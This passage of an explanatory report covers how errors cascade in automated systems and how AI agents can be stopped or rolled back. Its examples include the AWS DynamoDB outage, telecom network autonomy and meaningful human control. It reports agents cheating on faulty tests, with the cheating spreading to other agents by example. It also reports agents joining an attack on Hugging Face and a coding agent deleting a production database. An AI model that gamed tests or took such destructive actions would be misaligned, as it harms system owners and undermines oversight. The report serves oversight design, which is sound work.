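When reviewers and classifiers miss a harmful action, the damage depends on how fast the failure spreads and how soon someone can stop it. Errors in large automatic systems multiply in three ways: identical copies share a fault, one component's faulty output causes errors in the next, and recovery efforts overload the system.

### Three ways errors multiply

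On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that run its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in its checking program let the file through, and that computers crashed when they loaded it. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its security software in stages, and promised to do the same with these configuration files.

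Agents that run the same model share its weaknesses, and adding other models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some overlap is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but it still makes one model a weaker check on another.

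Suppose five models each get 10% of their decisions wrong, and a company follows the majority. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by 12 models, in which a majority vote of five gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would give. At that rate, the company would still be wrong more than 5% of the time.

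Errors also spread when agents build on each other's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested teams of agents on six common software frameworks and found that one planted error could lead to widespread failure. But an error doesn't always grow. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent sees the original request and all earlier answers, so a later agent may correct a false statement or add to it.

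Attempts to recover from a fault can overload a system, because software commonly resends a request that gets no answer in time. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault delays its answers, and users' software starts sending every request three times, so the server receives 240 requests a second. It stays overloaded after the fault ends, because its slow answers cause more retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the term "metastable" for a failure that outlasts its cause in this way. Such failures are rare but are a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

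### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had all three problems on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on.

Customers' software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a service's name into numerical addresses. Amazon constantly adds and replaces equipment, so it updates the directory automatically. A program called the planner writes plans that list the equipment to use. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply the plans, so updates continue if one fails. A lock lets only one enactor at a time update a given name.

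The failure came from a race, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and began to apply it. It then fell far behind.
2. The planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor applied the latest one.
3. The second enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
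4. The first enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check in step 1 was by now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. The directory had no addresses left for DynamoDB.

AWS says unusual delays made the first enactor late. In Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk, the Amazon engineer Craig Howard says the enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt.

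The next plan should have repaired the damage quickly. But whenever an enactor applied a plan, it also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could go back to it. There was now no plan to point to, and the code couldn't handle that. All three enactors ran the same code, so none of them could apply a new plan.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that identified the cause. They understood the problem by 12:38 a.m., but then found that many of their repair tools relied on the enactors. They restored the directory by hand at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes.

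The database's return caused more trouble. Amazon rents out capacity on physical servers. Each server needs a lease, a record that Amazon's management system renews every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the outage. The system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the renewals timed out and went back in the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

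New virtual machines then came into service before their network connections worked. The machines failed automatic health checks, and the automation responded by removing healthy equipment from the directory. Engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. According to Amazon, the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

Every other region ran the same planner and enactors, so the race could have happened in any of them. Amazon had suspended both programs worldwide by 5:38 a.m., before its engineers knew exactly what the race was. Existing addresses continued to work, and Amazon could do without automatic changes for a while. It had corrected the fault by 22 October and restarted the automation in all regions by 28 October.

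People had fixed all of these rules in advance, and the system still failed faster than its operators could follow. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, lists five mechanisms that contributed: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Amazon had added each of them to make the system more reliable or easier to manage. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was sound. Later changes had introduced the race, so a check of the original design would have missed it.

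Failures on this scale are rare. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the consultant Roman Siewko puts availability at 99.95% over five years and 99.84% over the latest year. Downtime of 0.16% over a year is 14 hours, so this one outage probably accounts for nearly all of it.

### Cheating that spreads by example

AI agents can pass on behaviours as well as errors. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments (with designs and predictions fixed beforehand) involving about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

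In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record showing each other's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Approval explains part of this. Among agents shown no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated when told in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But the example also showed agents how to cheat. After an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read the code.

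Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Exposure to cheating may not explain the whole gap, since agents in a separate experiment also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail the test.

The software fault in AT&T's switches in 1990 was already present in every switch when a message triggered it. Most of Vaid's agents, by contrast, followed the rule until they read another agent's work. The agents that cheated in the first experiment wrote their own code, so a search for copies of the original cheat wouldn't have found them.

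Cheating can carry over to new tasks to a limited extent. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. The behaviour seems to depend largely on what is in an agent's context, so starting fresh agents with a clean record may well remove it. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread.

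Warnings worked best early, before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Agents that object may also be unable to stop the others. The technology site tbreak summarises a study in which one agent's trick cleared 34 mathematics problems in 27 minutes through a shared library. About 24% of the agents objected but had no enforcement tools.

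Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because no correct program could pass.

Something similar may have happened outside an experiment on cheating. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, set up a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the behaviour spread through the board, but adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and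 OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### The cost of delay

The number of actions that agents take before a stop is:

actions before a stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

The company with a thousand agents takes 60,000 actions an hour, so a 15-minute delay allows 15,000 actions. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, that is 120 actions. Most of these may be harmless, so the formula gives an upper limit on the damage rather than an estimate. But if a bad behaviour is spreading, the harmful share rises during the delay. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

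Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how long a stop can realistically take when an organisation has prepared for one. A policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the program that checks incoming requests. Google had already built an emergency switch for the part of the program that failed. The times come from Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page that reproduces Google's report. The last two columns apply them to the company's agents.

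| Stage | Google's time | Agent actions meanwhile | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: staff start investigating | 2 minutes | 2,000 | 16 |
| Decide: staff find the cause and choose the switch | 8 minutes | 8,000 | 64 |
| Execute: staff prepare the switch and apply it everywhere | 30 minutes | 30,000 | 240 |
| Total | 40 minutes | 40,000 | 320 |

Three quarters of the delay came after Google's staff knew what to do. In the 2016 GPS timing fault, by contrast, detection alone took more than eight hours, so a faster switch would have made little difference. Google's outage also disabled monitoring that some customers ran on its cloud, so they got no warning. In Google's larger regions, restarted programs overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

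Some actions finish before anyone can stop them. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Only precautions taken beforehand could have protected the data, such as denying the agent permission to delete it or keeping a backup the agent couldn't reach.

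### Ways to stop an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graded responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it down. It also recommends that these controls work outside the agent's own reasoning, since a capable agent might otherwise resist or get around a shutdown.

| Method | What it does | What it leaves |
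|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions per minute | Harmful actions continue, but more slowly |
| Revoked credentials | Makes other services refuse the agent's requests | Access to any service that doesn't check for revocation |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier saved state | Effects outside the saved state |
| Known safe state | Puts the system in a condition that people have prepared for | Reduced service until people restart it |

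A rate limit gives the other methods more time to work. If the company limited its agents to 6,000 actions an hour, a 15-minute delay would allow 1,500 actions, about 12 of them irreversible. After its outage, Amazon announced a similar limit for load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. It restricts how much equipment one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. But a limit also slows useful work, including a correct response to a real emergency.

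Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from using other services even if nobody can find the computer it runs on. But an agent may hold several credentials, and it may have started subagents that hold their own. Perez argues that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere, because different companies control the model, the tools and the computers. Anyone can stop an escalator with one button, but an agent's work can be harder to stop. It may have to shut down in sequence, as a chemical plant does, and stopping it may affect other systems, as a stopped train affects the rest of the railway.

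Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where an AI agent could have been stopped, what was missing was mostly technical, while for harms involving information or money it was mostly the legal authority to order a stop. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are rough.

Which state is safe depends on what the system does. Amazon's frozen directory was safe because old addresses still worked. After its outage, Google decided that requests should go through if its checking program fails, which is sensible for a program that mainly enforces usage limits. An agent's permission check should normally block the action if the check itself fails, because letting the action through would remove the control when something has gone wrong.

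### Work left half done

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops the agent after 4,000 records, neither database is complete, and any program that reads only one of them will miss customers. Copying everything and checking the copy before deleting any originals would be safer, because a stop during the copying would leave the old database intact.

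Restarting a stopped agent can cause further harm. If someone stops an agent after it sends a payment but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may pay again when it resumes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying is safe only with evidence that the action didn't happen, that repeating it changes nothing, or that the receiving system discards duplicates. Rewinding one agent can also put it in conflict with others that have continued from the results it produced before the rewind.

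Some developers have adapted a database method that pairs each step with a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that run these actions in reverse order after a failure. In the example, the agent would copy the 4,000 records back and then delete them from the new database. This works only if every compensating action succeeds, and customers may have changed their details in the meantime.

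Ordinary rollback tools undo less than users might expect. Claude Code, for example, saves checkpoints so that users can undo its file edits. But according to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding to a checkpoint doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands, and usually doesn't undo those made by subagents or outside the session.

### Actions on other people's systems

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes according to what it takes to undo them:

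- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, need no undoing.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite. An agent can delete a file that it created.
- Compensable actions allow only a partial remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

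A better model can avoid a bad action, but it can't unsend an email. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last. The travel agent could reserve a seat and a room, and pay only when both fit the plan.

Actions on other people's systems usually fall into the last two classes. A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it can't restore a customer's inbox or a bank's accounts that way. The customer may already have acted on an email, and the bank has to agree before it returns any money. Amazon could repair its directory because it had authority over every record involved. The gym assistant in Australia couldn't put the stranger back on the waiting list.

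*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was their rarest capability, and that even fewer could undo effects outside their own systems. Most of the systems don't record which actions followed from a given piece of stored information, so if that information turns out to be false, operators can't tell which actions need repair.

The Singapore Consensus gives whoever controls the agent's computing environment a duty to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects. For effects outside that environment, this often means asking someone else to undo the change or paying for the damage. The company with 120 irreversible actions would first have to work out which were harmful and whom they affected, and it could do that only if it had logged them as they happened.

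## AI agents inside telecommunications networks

Telecommunications companies are giving AI agents some of the work of running their networks, so the networks and the agents are increasingly parts of one system. Fixed rules still pick the circuit for a call or the next router for a packet. The agents take over work from engineers in the operations centre, such as finding out why calls are failing and changing the settings that those rules use. When an agent changes a setting once, the equipment applies it to every call in the area.

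The Next Generation Mobile Networks (NGMN) Alliance, an association led by mobile operators, expects AI agents to use existing automation rather than replace it (*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, 2026). Specialised programs would make the radio adjustments that have to happen within 10 milliseconds to a second, and agents would make slower, more complex decisions.

### From scripts to agents

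Operators have automated repairs for years. When the same fault keeps occurring, engineers write the steps that fix it in a document called a runbook, then turn them into a script that runs when a certain alarm appears. Scripts work well for familiar faults in one part of the network. If a fault is new or involves several parts, engineers from different teams have to work it out together.

An agent starts from an intent, which is a goal that people set. In NGMN's example, the intent is to keep delay at 15 milliseconds. The agent turns this into short-term goals that depend on conditions, so it might move other traffic out of the way during a busy hour and do nothing at night.

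The chip company NVIDIA, which sells software for building such agents, describes three kinds of problem in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*. If the fault and its fix are both familiar, an agent only has to find and follow the right runbook. If the fix is familiar but could work better, agents compare several plans, for instance on energy use. If the problem is new, they search logs and measurements for an explanation. A script could handle much of the first kind, so agents are most useful for the other two. NVIDIA also expects operators to save successful solutions as reusable procedures, similar to runbooks.

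### One fault from alarm to escalation

Suppose a mast loses power at 6 p.m. and nearby phones start dropping calls. The operator's intent is that fewer than 1% of calls drop. NGMN describes a similar workflow, but the details and figures here are hypothetical.

1. Alarm: monitoring software detects that 3% of calls in the district are dropping, which is above its threshold.
2. Diagnosis: a supervising agent asks two others to investigate. The radio agent finds a silent mast, while the agent for the core network, which connects calls between masts, blames an overloaded server. The supervising agent sees that the server's load rose only after the mast failed, and accepts the radio agent's explanation.
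3. Trial: the agents test two plans on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Raising the power of four neighbouring masts reduces dropped calls to 1.4%, and tilting their antennas towards the gap reduces them to 0.7%.
4. Policy check: ordinary software compares the second plan with the operator's written limits, such as changing no more than five masts at once. The plan passes.
5. Execution: the agent sends the plan to the existing network controller, which saves the old settings and applies the new ones.
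6. Verification: ten minutes later, the monitoring software finds that 4% of calls are dropping. The tilted antennas serve a nearby stadium less well, and the digital twin didn't include tonight's match.
7. Rollback and escalation: the controller restores the old settings, and the agent passes the case to an engineer, who sends a technician with a generator.

The agents use judgement only to diagnose the fault and to devise and compare the plans. The alarm threshold, the policy limits, the controller's procedure and the target for success are all fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. An engineer could stop the process at any point and would have to approve any plan that exceeded the limits. But if the plan had worked, nobody would have had to look at it.

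The policy check tests only whether the proposed change is within bounds, not whether the diagnosis is right. The digital twin is limited by what engineers put into it. The software that brought down AT&T's switches in 1990 would have passed a simulation that didn't reproduce the timing of messages very closely. Verification catches some of these mistakes, but only after they have affected customers. In the example, restoring the old settings doesn't reconnect anyone who lost an emergency call during those ten minutes.

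NGMN wants another automatic check after the policy decision, because a model can produce a faulty command even for a plan the policy allows. NGMN also holds operators accountable for everything their agents do.

### Why operators want agents

Networks have become too complex for people to run by hand, according to Telecoms Tech News. An operator may have equipment from several manufacturers and millions of cells (the areas that individual antennas serve), which together generate more alarms in a day than control room staff can read. 5G adds to the complexity by letting operators divide one physical network into several virtual ones, each of which needs its own monitoring and tuning.

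Saving money is also a primary motive for operators, followed by faster fault repair, according to a March report by TM Forum, the industry association behind the network autonomy levels (summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 2026). Some operators think they could resolve 95% of fault reports without a person.

China Mobile claims that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut both its back-office maintenance workforce and its average repair time by about 30%. These are the company's own figures for a system it developed with a supplier, Huawei. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel cut repair times by only 6%, so the benefit seems to vary widely.

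The number of changes can matter as much as the speed of each one. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about 2,500 hours to make them. Saw's figure doesn't show how many of the adjustments helped, or whether an AI agent chose them.

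### How far operators have got

TM Forum and NGMN place most operators between Levels 2 and 3, where people still approve or coordinate much of the work. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. But Accenture, a consulting firm, puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap, since TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and is revising it.

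Level 4 certificates have multiplied much faster, because each covers a single task. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports from a TM Forum event that 20 operators held 53 of them in November 2026, up from six operators with 15 certificates a year earlier. Asian operators earned 87% of them. Assessors have generally relied on evidence that operators submit. In March, TM Forum (2026) announced that operators in China could also have their live networks tested, for the first time.

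A recent certificate in Malaysia shows how specific certification can be. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that DNB, the national 5G company, reached Level 4 for three of the five categories of radio fault that TM Forum assesses, using AI agents under human supervision. DNB says these three categories account for 98% of its everyday incidents, but that figure doesn't measure the damage incidents do, so the other 2% could still include some of the worst outages.

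A Level 4 certificate also doesn't necessarily involve an AI agent that plans its own work. The first went to an Ericsson system that saves energy at masts in Denmark, a job for which forecasting demand well may be enough. According to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*, the system has run on the live network since May 2024 and reduced the energy needed to send a gigabyte by about 5%.

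Telefónica, which operates in Spain, Germany and Brazil, says it had twelve Level 4 uses in full operation at the end of 2025. One of them adds network capacity automatically. Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) reports that the company aims for an average level of 3.75 by 2028 and doesn't expect to reach Level 4 overall until 2030.

Verizon, one of the largest American operators, is at an earlier stage. It plans to install Ericsson's radio network controller nationwide this year, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). The controller runs add-on programs called rApps. Verizon already uses one it wrote itself, which removes manual work when home internet connections switch between radio technologies. It still has to test and introduce others, including programs that detect unusual behaviour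 in a cell and explain the cause. Verizon aims to reach Level 4, but installing the controller nationwide won't achieve that by itself.

Singtel in Singapore recorded 19% higher data throughput in a trial of AI radio functions on its live network, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026). STC in Saudi Arabia has published a plan for autonomous operations by 2030. The software company Mavenir sells agents that learn repairs by watching operations staff, but Help Net Security's *Mavenir turns NOC knowledge into automation for autonomous networks* (2026) indicates that they complete repairs automatically only on Mavenir's own products.

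People also remain involved at the most advanced operators. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had stopped using people to review exceptions. Level 4 allows for this, since claims that a network runs without people usually apply only to its standard procedures.

### NGMN's conditions for Level 4

NGMN's August report argues that operators will accept Level 4 only if they can trust the AI as much as a skilled human operator and are confident in its security. It expects this to depend less on better AI models than on the systems around them. Its main requirements are:

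- Each agent has its own identity and a narrow role, and gets access only for the task at hand. The access then expires.
- Agents test changes on a digital twin before they touch the live network.
- Software monitors agents while they act, and can contain them and reverse their changes.
- Engineers can override an agent or use a kill switch, which must shut it down in an orderly way that protects the network and saves the records.
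- Agents leave records detailed enough for engineers to understand why they acted.

NGMN would introduce autonomy gradually. An agent would start under supervision, effectively at Level 3, and earn more responsibility if it performed well. This limits early damage, and companies treat new employees the same way. But a good record on routine faults is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a rare one. An agent may also behave differently on a digital twin than on the live network if it detects the simulation.

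The industry doesn't yet meet these conditions. Agents from different manufacturers lack a widely adopted common protocol and shared definitions, which NGMN says makes "true multi-vendor autonomy impossible" today. Existing frameworks include too little guidance on how engineers should receive escalations or override a running agent. The industry also hasn't settled how to measure an agent's trustworthiness, or how to handle agents that keep learning, which might pass a certification test and then fail the same test after changing their own behaviour.

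NGMN still favours going ahead, starting with limited tasks that people can watch. Its chairman, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, said operators would have to take controlled risks as they learn, according to Infocom. This is reasonable for changes that operators have a tested way to undo, such as a new antenna angle, but harder to defend for a change that could disconnect all of an operator's mobile customers, as one at AT&T did in 2024.

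### Level 4 without trust

TM Forum awards the Level 4 certificates, but Guy Lupo, one of its executives, warns against reading too much into them. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," he told TelecomTV in *Autonomous networks are one thing*. An agent might repair faults without help even though its operator can't establish where the model came from, what instructions it had, or whether a change was within its permissions. Lupo says logs may not be enough, because an operator has to be able to reconstruct the decision as well as know that something happened.

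The levels record which tasks the system performs, so two networks could both earn Level 4 for fault repair even if only one could explain a bad repair afterwards. AT&T was able to go back to its earlier program after the 1990 collapse, but an operator without good records of its agents' work might not know what to restore.

TM Forum and IBM's research institute surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 operators. According to *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* (Newman), 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that outsiders could review. Customers and regulators therefore mostly have to take the operators' word that their AI is trustworthy. The other operators' AI isn't necessarily unsafe, and some may have internal evidence that they can't or won't share.

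In the survey, operators deployed AI and set rules for it at roughly the same pace, though the researchers had expected deployment to be faster. The problem was proving that people and systems followed the rules. In an interview, one operator's chief AI officer said that boards would accept almost any risk for a press release about AI.

In October 2026, TM Forum and Accenture announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, with ten operators as founding participants. It covers an operator's policies, people, processes and technical controls, and operators will have to show evidence that the controls work. TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) reports that the organisations are still developing the certification and have given no launch date.

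The scheme will assess how an operator governs its AI as well as how well a model performs. That addresses the gap in the survey, though TM Forum has an interest in a survey result that supports its own certification. The scheme's value will depend largely on what evidence it accepts. A record of engineers stopping an agent during an unannounced test would be far more convincing than a written procedure for stopping one, which is easy to produce.

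Some developers have tried to build such controls. At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas that October, 40 teams worked on a simulated network. The winning team, from the software company Infosys, built a system that stops agents when they exceed set limits, such as spending limits, and passes the decision to a person.

### Navigation satellites

The US government's published description of GPS ground control includes no comparable role for AI agents. Telecom operators' arguments for using agents are also weaker for GPS, because its ground crew handles only about 30 routine uploads a day, while a large mobile operator has millions of cells to tune. Other countries' navigation systems may differ.

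## What makes human control meaningful

A network operator has little control over an AI agent, even with a reviewer and a kill switch, if the reviewer approves everything and nobody knows when to use the switch. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for enough control that the system responds to human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The term comes from the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Engineers now also apply it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software.

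### "Control" and "judgment" over weapons

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. Critics of autonomous weapons feared that machines couldn't tell civilians from fighters and that nobody would be responsible for a machine's war crimes. Some also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. The phrase combined these worries into one demand that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

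The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, refers to judgment instead of control. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment once, by deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, whereas control suggests that the commander can also limit or stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard, who preferred "control" because "judgment" was more passive. But "appropriate" is about as vague as "meaningful", and an engineer couldn't derive a design from either phrase alone.

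### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has done most of the drafting.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It combines the two rival terms and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this through measures such as:

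- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it disable itself.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Commanders would exercise much of their control by setting limits beforehand, as engineers do with a telephone exchange.

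The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report still affirms the need for human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. This is a serious loss because a commander who controls a weapon by choosing when and where to launch it has to be able to predict what it will do there. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the draft's requirements for testing and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

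States also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey said that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria wanted the agreed text to become the basis for negotiating a binding protocol.

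Austria did not get the outcome it wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" a possible instrument, without committing states to binding rules. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no single state has a veto, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

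### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account because policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. They start from the old puzzle of how people can control their actions and be responsible for them when everything they do has causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilist philosophers reply that causes don't rule out responsibility, as long as the action comes about in the right way. If they are right, responsibility doesn't depend on a special human power to escape causes, and a person might remain responsible even when a machine carries out part of the decision.

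In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described the right way to control an action as "guidance control". The process that leads to the action has to respond to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of situations it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason and act on it. If an agoraphobic man sees someone collapse in the street and knows he should help but cannot leave the house, he lacks guidance control over staying indoors.

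The process must also be the person's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. But someone who was brainwashed into acting has a good excuse, even if the process behind the action responds to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond a single mind to include the machines and other people through which someone acts. Responding to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

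### Tracking and tracing

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. A system tracks a human reason if both of these statements are true:

- When the reason applies, the system acts on it.
- If the reason didn't apply, the system would act differently.

Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. In a well-known example, a program did well at telling photos of wolves from photos of huskies, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

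A system can track the relevant reasons more easily if people simplify its surroundings. A car that can't interact safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists can't enter. A sandbox simplifies an AI agent's surroundings in the same way.

Tracing extends a familiar idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. With a machine, someone else may have made the earlier decision. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others can fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

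Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the same person must understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Even if they all mean well, nobody is in a position to prevent a disaster or can fairly be blamed for one.

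### The button and the telephone exchange

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. This arrangement can fail both conditions. If children walked into the target area, the light would still go on and the operator would still press the button, so the system doesn't track the most important reason not to fire. The operator doesn't know what sets off the light, and the designers may have assumed that the operator would check the target. In that case, the attack can't be traced to anyone with the required understanding.

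A telephone exchange that keeps ten circuits free for emergency calls can meet both conditions for meaningful human control with nobody in the building. When every other circuit is busy, it connects a call for an ambulance but refuses a call to a friend, because the telephone company wanted emergency calls to get through. The engineer who wrote the rule understands what it does and knows that people will hold her accountable if it fails.

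People disagree more about whether a weapon could meet the conditions in this way. Critics such as Peter Asaro require a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep sufficient control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that nobody has to be at the controls, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule can make a general responsible without giving them the knowledge they would need to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can obey the law in a particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

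Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who uses a weapon because it can't spare civilians controls it but is still guilty of a crime.

### Which reasons, and whose

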